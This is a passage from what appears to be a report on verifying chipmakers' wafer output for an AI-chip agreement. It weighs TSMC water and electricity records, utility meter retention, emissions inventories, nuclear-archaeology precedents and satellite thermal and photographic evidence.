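| Ultrapure water made | Rinse recipes, flow through idle tools | The fab |
| Wastewater discharged | Reuse rate, drainage from scrubbers and towers | The fab and the sewage plant |
| City water intake | Reuse rate, weather, use of other sources | The fab and the water utility |
| Permits for use and discharge | Expansion plans, local water policy | The authority that issues them |

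Of a fab's water measures, ultrapure water use tracks the number of wafers processed most closely, because it excludes evaporation, and because recycling doesn't change how much rinsing a wafer needs. Some of this use doesn't vary with production, since fabs keep water moving through idle tools to stop bacteria growing in the pipes. The amount used per wafer also changes with process recipes. By February 2022, a TSMC programme had saved 10.47 million tonnes of pure water by changing how its tools cleaned and processed wafers.

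The drawback is that only the fab has this reading. According to the Alliance for Water Stewardship, the monitoring system at the Hsinchu fabs records city water, process flow, discharge and rainwater every 15 seconds. An inspector would find these records very useful but would have to get them from the company under inspection.

Wastewater is usually the best guide to chip output among the water readings that outsiders hold. It excludes water that evaporates from cooling towers and includes wastewater from reclaimed and trucked supplies, which the city meter misses. Counting these supplies matters most at TSMC's Tainan fabs, which make some of its most advanced chips. TSMC reports that reclaimed water had reduced these fabs' use of city water by 31% by the end of 2024. An analyst with only the city's water bills could have mistaken this reduction for a fall in output.

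Wastewater still depends on the reuse rate, and some fabs may soon discharge very little. TSMC is building a water plant at its Arizona site that is intended to achieve near-zero liquid discharge. If such a plant works as planned, discharge readings will reveal almost nothing about production.

The chemicals in wastewater may not be a better guide. Fabs use a chemical called TMAH to develop the resist on each mask layer, so the amount they use should rise with the number of layers, but they remove or recover much of it before discharge. At the packaging plant in Taoyuan, the Alliance for Water Stewardship found no clear trend in the TMAH or copper in the effluent from 2017 to 2024, even though production capacity had grown.

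Permits are the least direct evidence of water use. They set a maximum for use or discharge, and a fab may stay well below it for years. Authorities can also change a permit for reasons unrelated to production. In 2017, one of the Hsinchu fabs revised its water plan because the science park was reallocating water among its tenants. A permit can still help date a planned expansion, and its limit could serve as a ceiling on water use if the fab had no other source.

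### Taiwan's drought in 2021

Taiwan's water shortage, which lasted from late 2020 to May 2021 according to the Taipei Times, gave analysts a chance to compare a fall in water supply with chip output. AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan’s Tech Industry Development* (2021) reports that officials asked manufacturers in the Hsinchu Science Park to use 13% less municipal water. In Taichung, the government announced a 15% cut for companies in two science parks from 6 April, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. The economics minister said this would not affect production at TSMC or Micron. The cuts in both places were due to rise to 17% if no rain came by 1 June, according to DW.

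Companies looked for other water sources. TSMC and UMC hired tanker trucks, and TSMC discussed using groundwater, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwan drought threatens to make chip shortage worse*. Micron expected the alternative supplies and extra conservation to raise its costs. In April TSMC began filtering treated sewage from a plant in Taichung and trucking it to its fabs, according to its *2021 Sustainability Report*. The system could supply 1,200 tonnes a day. TSMC's fabs in the Central Taiwan Science Park took about 62,000 tonnes of tap water a day in 2025, so even if they used much less in 2021, this source could have replaced only a few per cent of their supply.

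*Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use* (Barrett, 2021) reports that TSMC maintained from February to May that the drought had not affected production. The company and the minister had reasons to reassure customers during a global chip shortage, but the annual figures are consistent with their statements. TSMC's implied output rose 15% in 2021, from 602 to 691 million layers, while its tap water use rose only 7%.

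Those annual figures can't show how much of the gap came from the drought. A 15% cut lasting two months would lower a year's supply by only 2.5%. TSMC's process reuse rate also fell slightly, from 86.5% to 85.4%, so better recycling doesn't explain why each layer needed less water. Fuller fabs probably explain more of the drop, since part of a fab's water use doesn't change with output.

Monthly readings would have been more misleading. If the example fab lost 15% of its monthly supply, it could maintain production by raising its reuse rate from 80% to 89%. An analyst who still assumed 80% would conclude that output had fallen by 45%. Trucked water would also make the city's readings understate production, since it doesn't pass through the meter.

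A fall in water use can also reflect a real change in activity, as it did during a later shortage. From March to June 2024, the two Hsinchu fabs cut their water use by more than 6% through "temporary production adjustments", according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship. TSMC reported no days of production interruption from climate disasters that year, but both accounts could be true if the fabs postponed research wafers or moved work to other sites. An analyst could not distinguish these changes from better recycling using only a city water bill.

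### Whether water adds anything to electricity

If water and electricity were independent measures, an analyst could average two estimates and expect a smaller error. When each estimate has a typical error e, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the average has a typical error of

e × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If the electricity and water estimates each had a typical error of 20%, their average would be off by about 14% with unrelated errors (ρ = 0). With a correlation of 0.9, it would be off by 19.5%, so adding water use would barely improve the estimate.

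TSMC's figures suggest that its water and electricity use are highly correlated. It used 4.6 litres of water, including reclaimed water, per kilowatt-hour in 2021, 4.9 in 2023 and 5.2 in 2025. The ratio changed little even though output fell sharply and recovered in between. The next table repeats the 2023 test from the last section, dividing each reading by its 2022 average per wafer. TSMC shipped 12.0 million wafers in 2023.

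| Reading | Estimated wafers in 2023, million | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 16.8 | 40% too high |
| All water, including reclaimed | up to 16.6 | up to 38% too high |
| Wastewater | 16.3 | 36% too high |
| Tap water | 14.7 | 23% too high |

The estimate for all water is based on the 104.7 million cubic metres that TSMC reported for 2022, which may leave out some reclaimed water. If it does, the true error is smaller. The tap water estimate is the most accurate, but mainly because TSMC had moved 13 million cubic metres of its demand to reclaimed water. If it had done so in a year of rising output, the tap water estimate would have been too low.

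In early 2024, TSMC's electricity use and wastewater both suggested that it had made more than 16 million wafers. Their agreement was not strong confirmation, because both readings were high for largely the same reasons. Idle tools and new lines need both electricity and water, and extra layers raise the use of both. TSMC blamed unstable capacity utilisation for missing its water target in 2024.

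Some of the water use follows directly from the electricity use, through the cooling towers, and purifying and pumping water takes electricity. The cleaning programme that saved 10.47 million tonnes of pure water also saved 111.9 million kWh, or about 11 kWh per tonne. An analyst who didn't know about the new recipes might have attributed the small fall in water and electricity use to lower output.

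Water records are mainly useful for catching problems with the electricity data. A fab that starts generating its own power will draw less from the grid but discharge as much wastewater, and one that drills a well will take less city water but use as much electricity. A sudden change in the ratio of recorded electricity to recorded water is a reason to look for a new source of either, a change in water reuse, or a meter that covers different buildings. The records also usually come from different organisations, so falsifying both would be harder than falsifying one.

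Wastewater can also help distinguish a fab from a data centre with a similar electrical load. Data centres use water mainly for cooling, which leaves little to discharge. TSMC discharges about two-thirds of the water it takes in.

Water use can provide a second ceiling on output. TSMC's lowest water use per layer from 2021 to 2025 was 119.9 litres, in 2021. Dividing its 2023 water use of 114 million cubic metres by that figure gives a ceiling of about 950 million layers, slightly above the 897 million from electricity and well above the 573 million TSMC processed. Counting only tap water would lower the ceiling to 842 million, but this would not be a safe limit because it omits reclaimed water. The ceiling also assumes that TSMC could not have recycled more than it did in 2021. If a fab's reuse rate is unknown, the analyst would have to assume the highest plausible rate, which in most cases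 would make the water ceiling higher than the electricity one.

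## Bills, grid data and company reports as evidence

Estimates so far have mostly used TSMC's annual totals because they are public. Much finer readings exist, some for single machines. Records that reveal more about output are generally available to fewer people, and their owners may discard them sooner.

### Who holds which records

| Record | Holder | Typical resolution | How long it lasts | Who could get it |
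|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submeters inside the fab | The fab | One machine or system, seconds to minutes | Up to the company | Inspectors on site |
| Interval meter and bills | The utility | One grid connection, 15 minutes to a month | US minimum of 1 year for demand-meter records | The customer, regulators, courts |
| Substation and system logs | The utility or grid operator | One substation or line, hourly or finer | US minimum of 3 years | Regulators, courts |
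| Industry statistics | Utilities, research institutes | One industry or district, monthly | Permanent once published | Anyone |
| Company reports | The company | Usually the whole company, yearly | Permanent once published | Anyone |

Only the fab has submeter readings. With a few months of them, an inspector could separate the tools' electricity use from that of the fans and chillers, and measure the fixed load instead of guessing it.

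The utility owns the meter at the grid connection. Large customers usually have interval meters, which store a reading every 15 minutes to an hour. Taiwan's utility, Taipower, is 98.25% state-owned, according to its monthly summary, *簡明月報* (2026). Taipower also has a system for monitoring the power of large users in the Central Taiwan Science Park, home to TSMC's Fab 15. South Korean fabs deal with KEPCO, which is also state-controlled. In China, two companies owned by the central government run most of the grid. American fabs buy from many utilities, some private and some public.

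Utilities normally keep a customer's readings confidential, but a regulator or court can usually demand them, and a government that owns the utility may only have to ask.

Substation logs record the power flowing through each transformer and line. A large fab often has its own substation, and the log then measures the fab's electricity use nearly as well as the fab's own meter. Photographs can also provide information about a grid. Reeves reconstructed part of the Urals grid from one.

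Utilities' published statistics are much coarser. Taipower's summary for February 2026 splits 16.0 billion kWh of sales into "lighting" customers and "power" customers. Local figures from its district offices don't help much either. In October 2025, one Taipei office grouped together all 14,970 of its power customers, out of about a million customers in total (Taipower, 2025).

Most chipmakers, including China's largest, SMIC, report their electricity use once a year for the whole company. The think tank interface added up the reports of 29 chipmakers and found that they used 145,595 GWh in 2024, about 2.5 times the 2015 total.

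Emissions reporting can reveal more. DNV's *溫室氣體排放量查驗聲明書* (2025) is a certifier's statement on the greenhouse gases that TSMC's Taiwanese plants emitted in 2024. It lists 33 plants separately, with the emissions from each one's purchased electricity. DNV used the same factor for every plant, 0.494 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, so dividing by it gives the electricity:

GWh = tonnes of CO₂ equivalent ÷ 494

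Electricity for the 33 plants totals about 22,100 GWh. An analyst can therefore work out, without asking TSMC or Taipower, how much grid electricity TSMC bought for a single building in 2024.

Other plants in Taiwan have similar inventories, though with less outside checking. The Central Taiwan Science Park Bureau's *Greenhouse gas management* describes how the bureau collects emissions figures from the park's 15 largest manufacturers by turnover. For 2022, five had to register an inventory with the government, two more hired outside checkers, and the other eight checked their own figures.

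### How long the records survive

*Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires utilities under federal jurisdiction to keep demand-meter records for one year, substation logs and system operators' daily logs for three, and monthly revenue summaries for five. They must keep general ledgers for ten years, but these don't show when a customer used power.

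These are minimum periods, and many utilities probably keep digital records for longer. Still, by October 2026 an American utility could legally have destroyed its substation logs from before October 2023. If an agreement on AI chips took three years to negotiate, logs from before the talks might no longer exist when it took effect.

Under the same rules, a utility involved in litigation or a government proceeding must keep all relevant records until the matter ends, so a regulator could protect the readings for particular fabs by opening a proceeding before the retention period expires. If a utility loses records during the retention period, it has 90 days from discovering the loss to send the regulator a certified statement explaining what happened.

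### What a reading covers

A meter or a report may cover much more than wafer production. TSMC's Fab 12 shares the company's official address, so the fab's 520 GWh in 2024 may include the head office. Six of the 33 plants on DNV's list do advanced packaging and testing, and they used about 1,300 GWh, or 6% of the total, without processing wafers the way a fab does. Fab 20's first phase used almost 400 GWh, although the site was still new.

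A campus total can hide an entire production line. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan has eight phases on DNV's list:

| Phase of Fab 18 | Purchased electricity in 2024, GWh |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,135 |
| 2 | 1,009 |
| 3 | 961 |
| 4 | 761 |
| 5 | 821 |
| 6 | 776 |
| 7 | 756 |
| 8 | 735 |
| Whole campus | 6,954 |

Suppose a company with a campus like this left one line out of its declaration, and the line processed 10,000 wafers a month at 2,000 kWh each. The line would use 240 GWh a year, a third of phase 8's electricity but only 3.5% of the campus total. The two earlier estimates for a 3 nm wafer differ by about 15%, so an analyst could not detect the missing line from the campus total. At 60 accelerator dies per wafer, the line could make 7.2 million dies a year, including defective ones.

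If the company instead ran the extra wafers on machines that were already switched on, each wafer might add only 600 kWh. The hidden wafers would then raise the campus total by 1% and phase 8's total by 10%.

The level of detail can vary even within one document. DNV's list breaks Fab 18 down by phase but has a single entry for Fab 15B in Taichung, so Fab 15B's production lines can't be separated. That entry is 3,300 GWh, about 270 GWh more than the four smallest phases of Fab 18 combined.

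Emissions accounts usually treat contracted wind and solar power as emitting nothing, so converting emissions back into electricity leaves that power out. *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway* (Chao, 2026) gives the renewable share of electricity at TSMC's Taiwanese fabs as 11.4% for 2025, the first year TSMC disclosed it, and an estimated 6.2% for 2024. An analyst who converted emissions in both years would understate 2025 electricity use relative to 2024 by about 5.5%. If 30% of the load varies with output, the wafer estimate for 2025 would be about 18% too low.

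For some fabs, electricity use cannot be calculated from reported emissions at all. TSMC's *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies* appears to give zero emissions from purchased electricity for its fabs in Washington state and Japan, because TSMC matches all its overseas consumption with renewable energy. Emissions calculated from the local grid's average carbon intensity would avoid this problem, but only 17 of the 29 companies interface covers report them.

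Utility sales also leave out electricity that manufacturers buy from other suppliers. In July 2026 Taipower's high-voltage sales to manufacturers were 5.04% lower than a year earlier, while the manufacturers' actual use fell by only 0.71%, according to 台灣綜合研究院's *2026年7月份EPI電力景氣指數* (2026). The difference was mostly renewable power from these other suppliers. Much of it still reaches the customer over Taipower's wires and through the same meter, so an analyst should ask the utility for meter readings rather than sales figures.

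Grid meters miss electricity generated on site. This matters little for TSMC in Taiwan, where its solar panels have a combined capacity of 8.45 MW, according to Chao. Gas-fired plants are a bigger problem. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, has built them to supply its own fabs, so an analyst would also need the plants' fuel or output records.

Company reports can also change coverage from year to year. When a company adds a subsidiary, such as TSMC's Japanese fab, its total rises even if use at the older fabs stays the same. Reports may also mix different kinds of energy. TSMC gives its total energy use for 2024 as 98.8 million gigajoules, or 27,500 GWh, of which grid electricity made up 93%. Treating the whole figure as grid electricity would overstate it by 7.5%.

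### An index of industry built on electricity use

The Taiwan Research Institute (台灣綜合研究院) already uses utility data to track Taiwan's manufacturers. Its monthly Electricity Prosperity Index combines Taipower's high-voltage sales with the electricity that companies generate themselves, and covers 24,932 large users. The institute adjusts the figures for weather and energy saving and reports the result as one of five colours, with red for a boom and blue for a decline. It usually publishes the index within about three weeks of the end of the month.

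The releases set each industry's electricity use beside its export orders. In December 2025 the changes from a year earlier were as follows, according to 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年12月份EPI電力景氣指數* (2026):

| Industry | Electricity use | Export orders for the nearest product group |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | +10.8% | +39.9% |
| Computers, electronics and optical goods | +9.8% | +60.8% |
| Machinery | −0.5% | +17.2% |
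| Chemical materials | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Steel | −12.3% | −2.5% |
| Textiles | −14.9% | −13.5% |

The industries ranked the same by electricity use as by export orders, except that the top two were swapped. But electricity use was a poor guide to how much orders changed. Unlike a count of wafers, export orders measure value, so they also rise when chips become more expensive, and they include some goods made in factories outside Taiwan.

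The institute also estimates economic growth, but those estimates seem to depend little on electricity use. Heavy users' consumption grew by 0.34% in July 2025, and the institute estimated economic growth for that month at 3.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Power index shows slight economic decline in July* (2025). In July 2026 consumption grew by only 0.21%, but the growth estimate was 12.0%, so other information must have driven most of the change. The estimates can also be badly wrong. In October 2025, 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年9月份EPI電力景氣指數* (2025) put third-quarter growth at 3.8%, but the government's first official figure, released days later, was above 7%.

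It is less clear whether electricity use can predict exports. A fab's consumption should rise before its shipments do, but the releases compare electricity use with orders in the same month, so they can't show whether it does. The Taipei Times reported in 2024 that the institute uses export orders for electronics as its leading indicator and expects them to show up in exports one to three months later.

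That article also reports that TSMC's electricity use in June 2024 was 5.8% higher than a year earlier, so the institute evidently sees company-level data within weeks. Over all of 2024, though, TSMC's implied output grew about twice as fast as its electricity use.

Monthly growth in electricity use by Taiwan's chip industry varies widely. Consumption passed 4.5 billion kWh for the first time in September 2026, up 11.55% on the year, according to 聯合新聞網's news report *電力景氣連18紅！半導體用電單月45億度寫新高 估全年破500億度*. In October the increase was only 0.17%, although advanced lines were still running at high utilisation. Most of the slowdown was due to a high base, as consumption had risen 13.87% in October 2025, according to 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年10月份EPI電力景氣指數* (2025). An analyst needs the kilowatt-hours themselves, because zero growth can mean either that consumption stayed low or that it stayed at a record high.

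The US Federal Reserve once surveyed utilities to help track output in twenty industries, according to its *Electric Power Explanatory Notes*. The survey was voluntary and covered about half of electricity sales to manufacturers in 1997. Fewer utilities answered over time, and by 2004 coverage was nearly 40% below its 1993 peak. In 2005 the Federal Reserve ended the survey and began using production workers' hours to track those industries.

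Its staff had also faced the problem of products that take a lot of electricity to make. They published a separate total that excluded civilian nuclear materials, because that industry's share of the country's electricity use was far larger than its share of economic output. Most of that electricity presumably went to uranium enrichment at plants like Portsmouth.

### Rebuilding a reactor's history from its records

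Arms control offers a closer precedent for using old operating records. In 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of them to support its declaration of how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed that experts get full access to the records, including the originals. Little is publicly known about what the pages showed, according to *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, *Science & Global Security*, 2022).

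To find out what such records could establish, Reistad and colleagues tried the approach on JEEP II, a small research reactor in Norway that ran from the 1960s until 2018. Operators wrote in logbooks at least once an hour for the reactor's whole life. Machines also recorded sensor readings, first on rolls of paper and later digitally.

The researchers compared records from two sensors for one week in early 2010. One sensor measured how much the cooling water warmed as it passed through the reactor, and a pen recorder plotted the readings on paper. The other measured radiation, and a digital recorder saved the readings every 20 seconds. On the day they examined most closely, both records showed the same six shutdowns. Over the week, the reactor produced 66.9% of the energy it would have produced at constant full power.

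The result covers one week at a cooperative civilian site, and the researchers did not estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made. They also relied on a former operator to explain the entries. But the comparison showed that readings from one instrument can be used years later to confirm readings from another that measured something different.

For a fab, the nearest equivalent is to compare the utility's interval readings with the fab's own submeters, or with the 15-second water records that the Hsinchu fabs keep. Agreement in the timing of outages, maintenance and new equipment would be strong evidence that the records are genuine, but much weaker evidence of output. A reactor's heat comes from the same fission that makes plutonium, so production can be estimated almost directly from its energy record, whereas a fab's record would look nearly flat whether it was making few chips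 or many.

Reistad and colleagues also suggest making later changes to the records detectable. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of the data file for their test week, like the one proposed for TSMC's archive of chip identifiers. A utility could do the same for all its old meter files, though this would not reveal changes made before the fingerprints were published.

The Norwegian paper rolls were nearly lost. About 75 of them, from 2008 to 2013, were still on a shelf, labelled for disposal after five years.

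*Nuclear archaeology* (Figueroa and Göttsche, 2019) argues for combining records and physical measurements in one systematic framework, so that inconsistencies between them stand out. One way to do this is with Bayesian statistics, where the analyst lists the possible histories of a facility, calculates what evidence each would have left, and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence found. The same approach would work for a fab with electricity and wastewater readings, provided the analyst allows for the strong correlation between their errors.

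### Testing a declaration against utility records

A utility loses money if the meter reads too low, and its customer loses money if the meter reads too high, so both have a reason to keep it accurate. A fab that later understates its output can change its own production records, but not the utility's copies of its bills.

Changing the utility's records convincingly would also take more than one edit, because the electricity entering a substation has to match what leaves it:

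electricity entering = sum of customers' readings + losses

Suppose a substation takes in 1,000 GWh a year and delivers 800 GWh to a fab and 185 GWh to other customers, which leaves 15 GWh for losses. If someone falsely lowers the fab's reading by 100 GWh, the losses appear to rise from 1.5% to 11.5%. To hide the discrepancy, the forger would also have to change the substation logs or spread the missing electricity over other customers' bills.

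Genuine records may still not settle whether a declaration is true. The example fab from earlier has a fixed load of 700 GWh a year and uses 600 kWh for each extra wafer. If its owner declares 200,000 wafers and the inspectors suspect 300,000, the fab should have used 820 GWh in the first case and 880 GWh in the second. A utility record of 870 GWh would fit the higher figure better.

How much better the reading fits 300,000 wafers than 200,000 depends on how well the inspectors know the fixed load and the electricity use per wafer. If their predictions are typically off by 50 GWh, with normally distributed errors, the reading is only 1.6 times as likely under 300,000 wafers as under 200,000, which is almost no evidence. If submeters or a past shutdown let them predict consumption to within 15 GWh, the reading is about 200 times as likely. A utility record is therefore far more useful when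 inspectors can also get some readings from inside the fab.

Chao asks TSMC to report its capacity and its electricity use per unit of output at each node to Taipower and Taiwan's energy regulator. He wants the figures for planning the power supply, but reporting them would also mean that an organisation other than TSMC had both inputs for estimating chip production.

A utility's records are a much less independent check on a fab when the state controls both. In China, the central government owns the main grid companies, and state investors hold large stakes in SMIC. If the government wanted to hide output, it could order the grid companies and SMIC to produce matching records. Taiwan's government could also pressure Taipower, so Taipower's readings are a better check on TSMC than on the government.

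A state might not need to forge records, since, as Reistad and colleagues point out, it could claim they were lost or destroyed. Inspectors could ask why one plant's readings had vanished while its neighbours' survived, but they couldn't estimate the plant's wafer output from the missing readings.

The most trustworthy records from such a country are those that left it before anyone had a reason to change them. Copies of old company reports and industry statistics exist abroad, where the government can't easily revise them. But these records are also the least detailed, and at best they put an upper limit on how much a whole company or industry could have made.

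## What satellites can show

A government that owns both a chipmaker and the grid can change their records, but not pictures that foreign satellites have already taken. Archived pictures can show when a fab was built and roughly how big it is. Infrared images and steam can show whether it is switched on. Each gives at best a rough upper limit on how many wafers the fab has processed.

The most careful published tests concern gaseous diffusion plants, which are larger and hotter than fabs and in most ways simpler.

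### How a thermal image becomes a roof temperature

Every surface gives off infrared light, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal sensor measures the infrared that reaches it from each patch of ground, or pixel. This quantity is called radiance. Landsat-5, an American satellite that went up in 1984, stored each reading as a whole number, D, from 0 to 255. Bernstein used the standard calibration to convert D into a radiance, L, and L into a temperature, T, in kelvin:

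L = 0.1238 + 0.00561 × D

T = 1260.56 ÷ ln(60.776 ÷ L + 1)

A reading of 130 gives 294.5 K, or about 21 °C, and a reading of 131 gives about 0.4 °C more. The sensor can't register a smaller change, though in practice its resolution is 0.5 to 1 °C.

The formula assumes a surface that radiates perfectly, but real roofs radiate somewhat less, depending on their material. Bernstein assumed 90% for Portsmouth's gravel roofs without measuring it, and a 5% change in that figure on one building would shift its apparent temperature by 2 to 3 °C. Haze and humidity also shift the readings. He therefore compared each roof with the average for the surrounding scene and with the other roofs, which cancels any error that affects the whole image equally.

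### The Portsmouth test

Bernstein found about 200 archived images of the Portsmouth plant from 1988 to 1998. About 50 remained after he discarded the cloudy and faulty ones and those he couldn't preview. He analysed one from 16 February 1991, when the plant was making weapon-grade uranium, and one from 12 March 1994, when it was making reactor fuel. Each pixel covered 120 by 120 metres, so even the largest building filled only about nine pixels.

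The air under the plant's ceilings was at about 60 °C. Bernstein calculated that this would keep the roofs 14 °C warmer than outside air at 4 °C, and 6 °C warmer on a 35 °C day, before any heating by the sun. For most of the year he expected a difference of 10 to 15 °C or more. The roofs turned out as follows:

| Building | Above surroundings, February 1991 | Above surroundings, March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
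| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings stood out clearly on both days, but their roofs were much warmer relative to their surroundings in 1994, even though one building had nearly stopped work by then. Weather explains most of the difference. A breeze was blowing in 1991, and Bernstein estimated that a 15 mph wind would cool the roofs by about 14 °C. The 1994 image was taken on a calm morning, and he estimated that the sun warmed the roofs by around 5 °C.

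The building that had nearly stopped was 326, where operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages. Its roof cooled relative to the others, and the gap between it and building 333 grew from 0.6 °C in 1991 to 4 °C in 1994. Bernstein didn't count this as a detection. The supplier had smoothed the images, which mixes in some of the cooler ground around each building and could have produced 2 °C of the gap. A change in one roof's surface could have added another 2 °C or more, and the wind in 1991 may not have cooled all the roofs equally.

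He also had no image of the plant when it was completely shut down. Even an idle building would look warmer than the ground on a sunny morning, because a hollow building loses heat less easily than soil does.

He concluded that thermal images would very likely show whether a large diffusion plant was running, in clear weather and for most of the year. It remained uncertain whether they could show the shutdown of a single building, and changes within a building would be invisible at almost any resolution. He recommended using the images to decide when to inspect a plant, but not relying on them alone to verify an agreement.

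### Steam from cooling towers

*Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) reports that more than 90% of a diffusion plant's electricity becomes heat that the cooling system must remove. In a wet cooling tower, hot water evaporates into rising air. The air leaves nearly saturated and cools as it mixes with outside air, so some of the vapour condenses into a visible plume.

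Plume length depends heavily on the weather. For the large towers of a Soviet plutonium complex, Zhang and von Hippel calculated plumes of 50 to 500 metres at 20 °C and 80% humidity, depending on how quickly the air mixed, and 20 to 200 metres at 50% humidity. Even a short plume would show up in an image with one-metre pixels, which commercial satellites had then just begun to supply.

Zhang and von Hippel used satellite images to judge whether China's gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which enriched uranium, was operating. The plant's main building didn't show up in a Landsat-5 thermal image from February 1989. The plant could have been idle, but the building was also only 60 metres wide, half the width of a pixel, so the colder ground around it might have masked its heat. An image from February 2000, with one-metre resolution, showed two rows of eight cooling towers with no steam above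 them, and Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the plant wasn't operating. The same image showed plumes at a nearby coal-fired power station, so the air that morning was probably cold or damp enough for plumes to form.

A companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating* (2000), limits its conclusion to cases without "significant concealment efforts".

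### What a fab would look like in infrared

The example fab from earlier sections uses 1,000 GWh a year, or 114 MW on average, which is about as much as one of the larger phases of TSMC's Fab 18. If its main building has a roof of 200 by 200 metres, that is about 2,850 watts per square metre of roof. The other figures in the table come from Zhang and von Hippel.

| Site | Power per square metre of roof |
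|---|---|
| Example fab | 2,850 W |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | 2,600 W |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, at full capacity | 2,400 W |
| Small centrifuge plant in the Netherlands | 150–460 W |
| Ordinary US office building | 70 W |

If including the roofs of the fab's utility buildings doubled the total area, the fab's figure would halve but still be far above the centrifuge plant's. On power alone, a fab looks like a good target for a thermal satellite.

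But what warms a roof is the air underneath it, and a fab is cool inside. Bernstein's equation for the heat flowing through each square metre of roof is

k × (T_in − T_roof) ÷ d = C × (T_roof − T_air) + ε × σ × (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

The left side is the heat that passes through a roof of thickness d and conductivity k. The right side is the heat the roof loses to still air and by radiation. Bernstein used 0.5 watts per metre per degree for k, 0.1 metres for d, 10 watts per square metre per degree for C, and 0.9 for ε, which is the roof's radiation as a fraction of a perfect emitter's. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and the temperatures in the last term are in kelvin. The next table uses the same values but assumes a clean room at 22 °C under the roof instead of compressors at 60 °C.

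| Outside air | Diffusion plant's roof compared with the air | Fab's roof compared with the air |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 14 °C warmer | 5 °C warmer |
| 15 °C | 11 °C warmer | 2 °C warmer |
| 35 °C | 6 °C warmer | 3 °C cooler |

Any building with the same roof and heated to 22 °C, such as a supermarket, would give the same readings. A modern roof also insulates much better than Bernstein's. With ten times the insulation, the fab's roof would be only 0.6 °C warmer than the air on the 4 °C day, close to Landsat's detection limit.

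On that 4 °C day, the diffusion plant loses about 210 watts through each square metre of its roof, or 8% of its power, while the fab loses 67 watts per square metre, or about 2%. Nearly all the rest of the fab's heat leaves through its chillers, cooling towers and exhaust stacks. An analyst also can't infer anything about production from the roof's temperature, because the clean room stays at 22 °C whether the tools are busy or idle.

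Newer satellites see more detail, but for past years the archive consists mostly of coarse images:

| Satellite | Launch | Thermal pixel | Pixels on the example fab's roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 1984 | 120 m | 3 |
| Landsat-7 | 1999 | 60 m | 11 |
| ASTER, on NASA's Terra | 1999 | 90 m | 5 |
| Landsat-9 | 2021 | 100 m | 4 |
| HotSat-2 | 2026 | 3.5 m at best | about 3,300 |

Bernstein's rough minimum for detecting a working plant was ten pixels, which only Landsat-7 and HotSat-2 reach for this roof. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, could pick out single cooling towers. A large tower fan is about 5.5 metres across, so its opening would cover about two pixels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, using such images to study data centres is left to future research. HotSat-2 also has no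 images of fabs from 2023.

### Whether a fab exists, and since when

Ordinary satellite photographs are better than thermal ones for finding and dating a fab. At a resolution of 50 cm, an analyst can usually make out the main building, the substation, the backup generators and the cooling equipment. Large data centres have all of these features too, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not be able to find data centres from images alone if they don't already know where to look. Fabs should be a little easier to identify, because they also need tanks for bulk gases and chemicals and a large water treatment plant. In China, the substation is often inside a building and so not visible.

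The Soviet record suggests that large sites are hard to hide for long, while ordinary-looking ones can escape notice. By 1965, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet site that made plutonium or enriched uranium, according to Bukharin. But it isn't clear that the CIA knew about the factories that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, some of which were in large cities and had no distinctive features. A leading-edge fab is more like the plutonium and enrichment sites, though a small, older fab in an industrial park could be more like the parts factories.

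The date a fab opened matters as much as its existence, because an error in the start date carries over into the estimated total, as it did in Zhang's estimates for the Heping plant. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, fine enough to show when builders cleared a site and put on a roof. Higher-resolution images can show when the cooling equipment arrived.

Companies' own dates can be less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists tracked construction of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The main frame, if that is what the announcement referred to, was only nearing completion in August. For the example fab, a four-month error in the start date would change the production estimate by up to 167,000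 wafers at full output.

A satellite image gives only the earliest date a fab could have started production. After the building is complete, the owner still has to install the tools and qualify the process, and TSMC's new fabs produced very few layers during that stage. Production of wafers that count towards a stockpile could easily start a year after the roof went on.

Several published studies use satellite images to follow Chinese fabs. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings as effectively one fab, because an automated overhead track in the bridge between them can move wafers from one to the other. The US government treats the buildings as separate. One is on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it, while the other can import equipment for what its owner describes as older processes.

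If wafers cross the bridge for part of their processing, a meter on one building records only part of the electricity used to process each wafer, and an analyst who treated that building as a complete fab would undercount the wafers.

Patel and colleagues also point to neighbouring fabs in Shenzhen that have different legal owners. Pengjin, which isn't on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, which is. The images show that the two are close together. Patel and colleagues infer that they will share equipment, which is plausible given the firms' links to Huawei, but images can't confirm it.

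In a similar study in May 2025, the Financial Times compared images from 2022 and April 2025 and reported that Huawei was building three advanced fabs in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Moves Toward Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency*. Two of the three reportedly belong to other companies. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* names PXW and Pensun as operators of fabs in the area and calls the companies closely linked.

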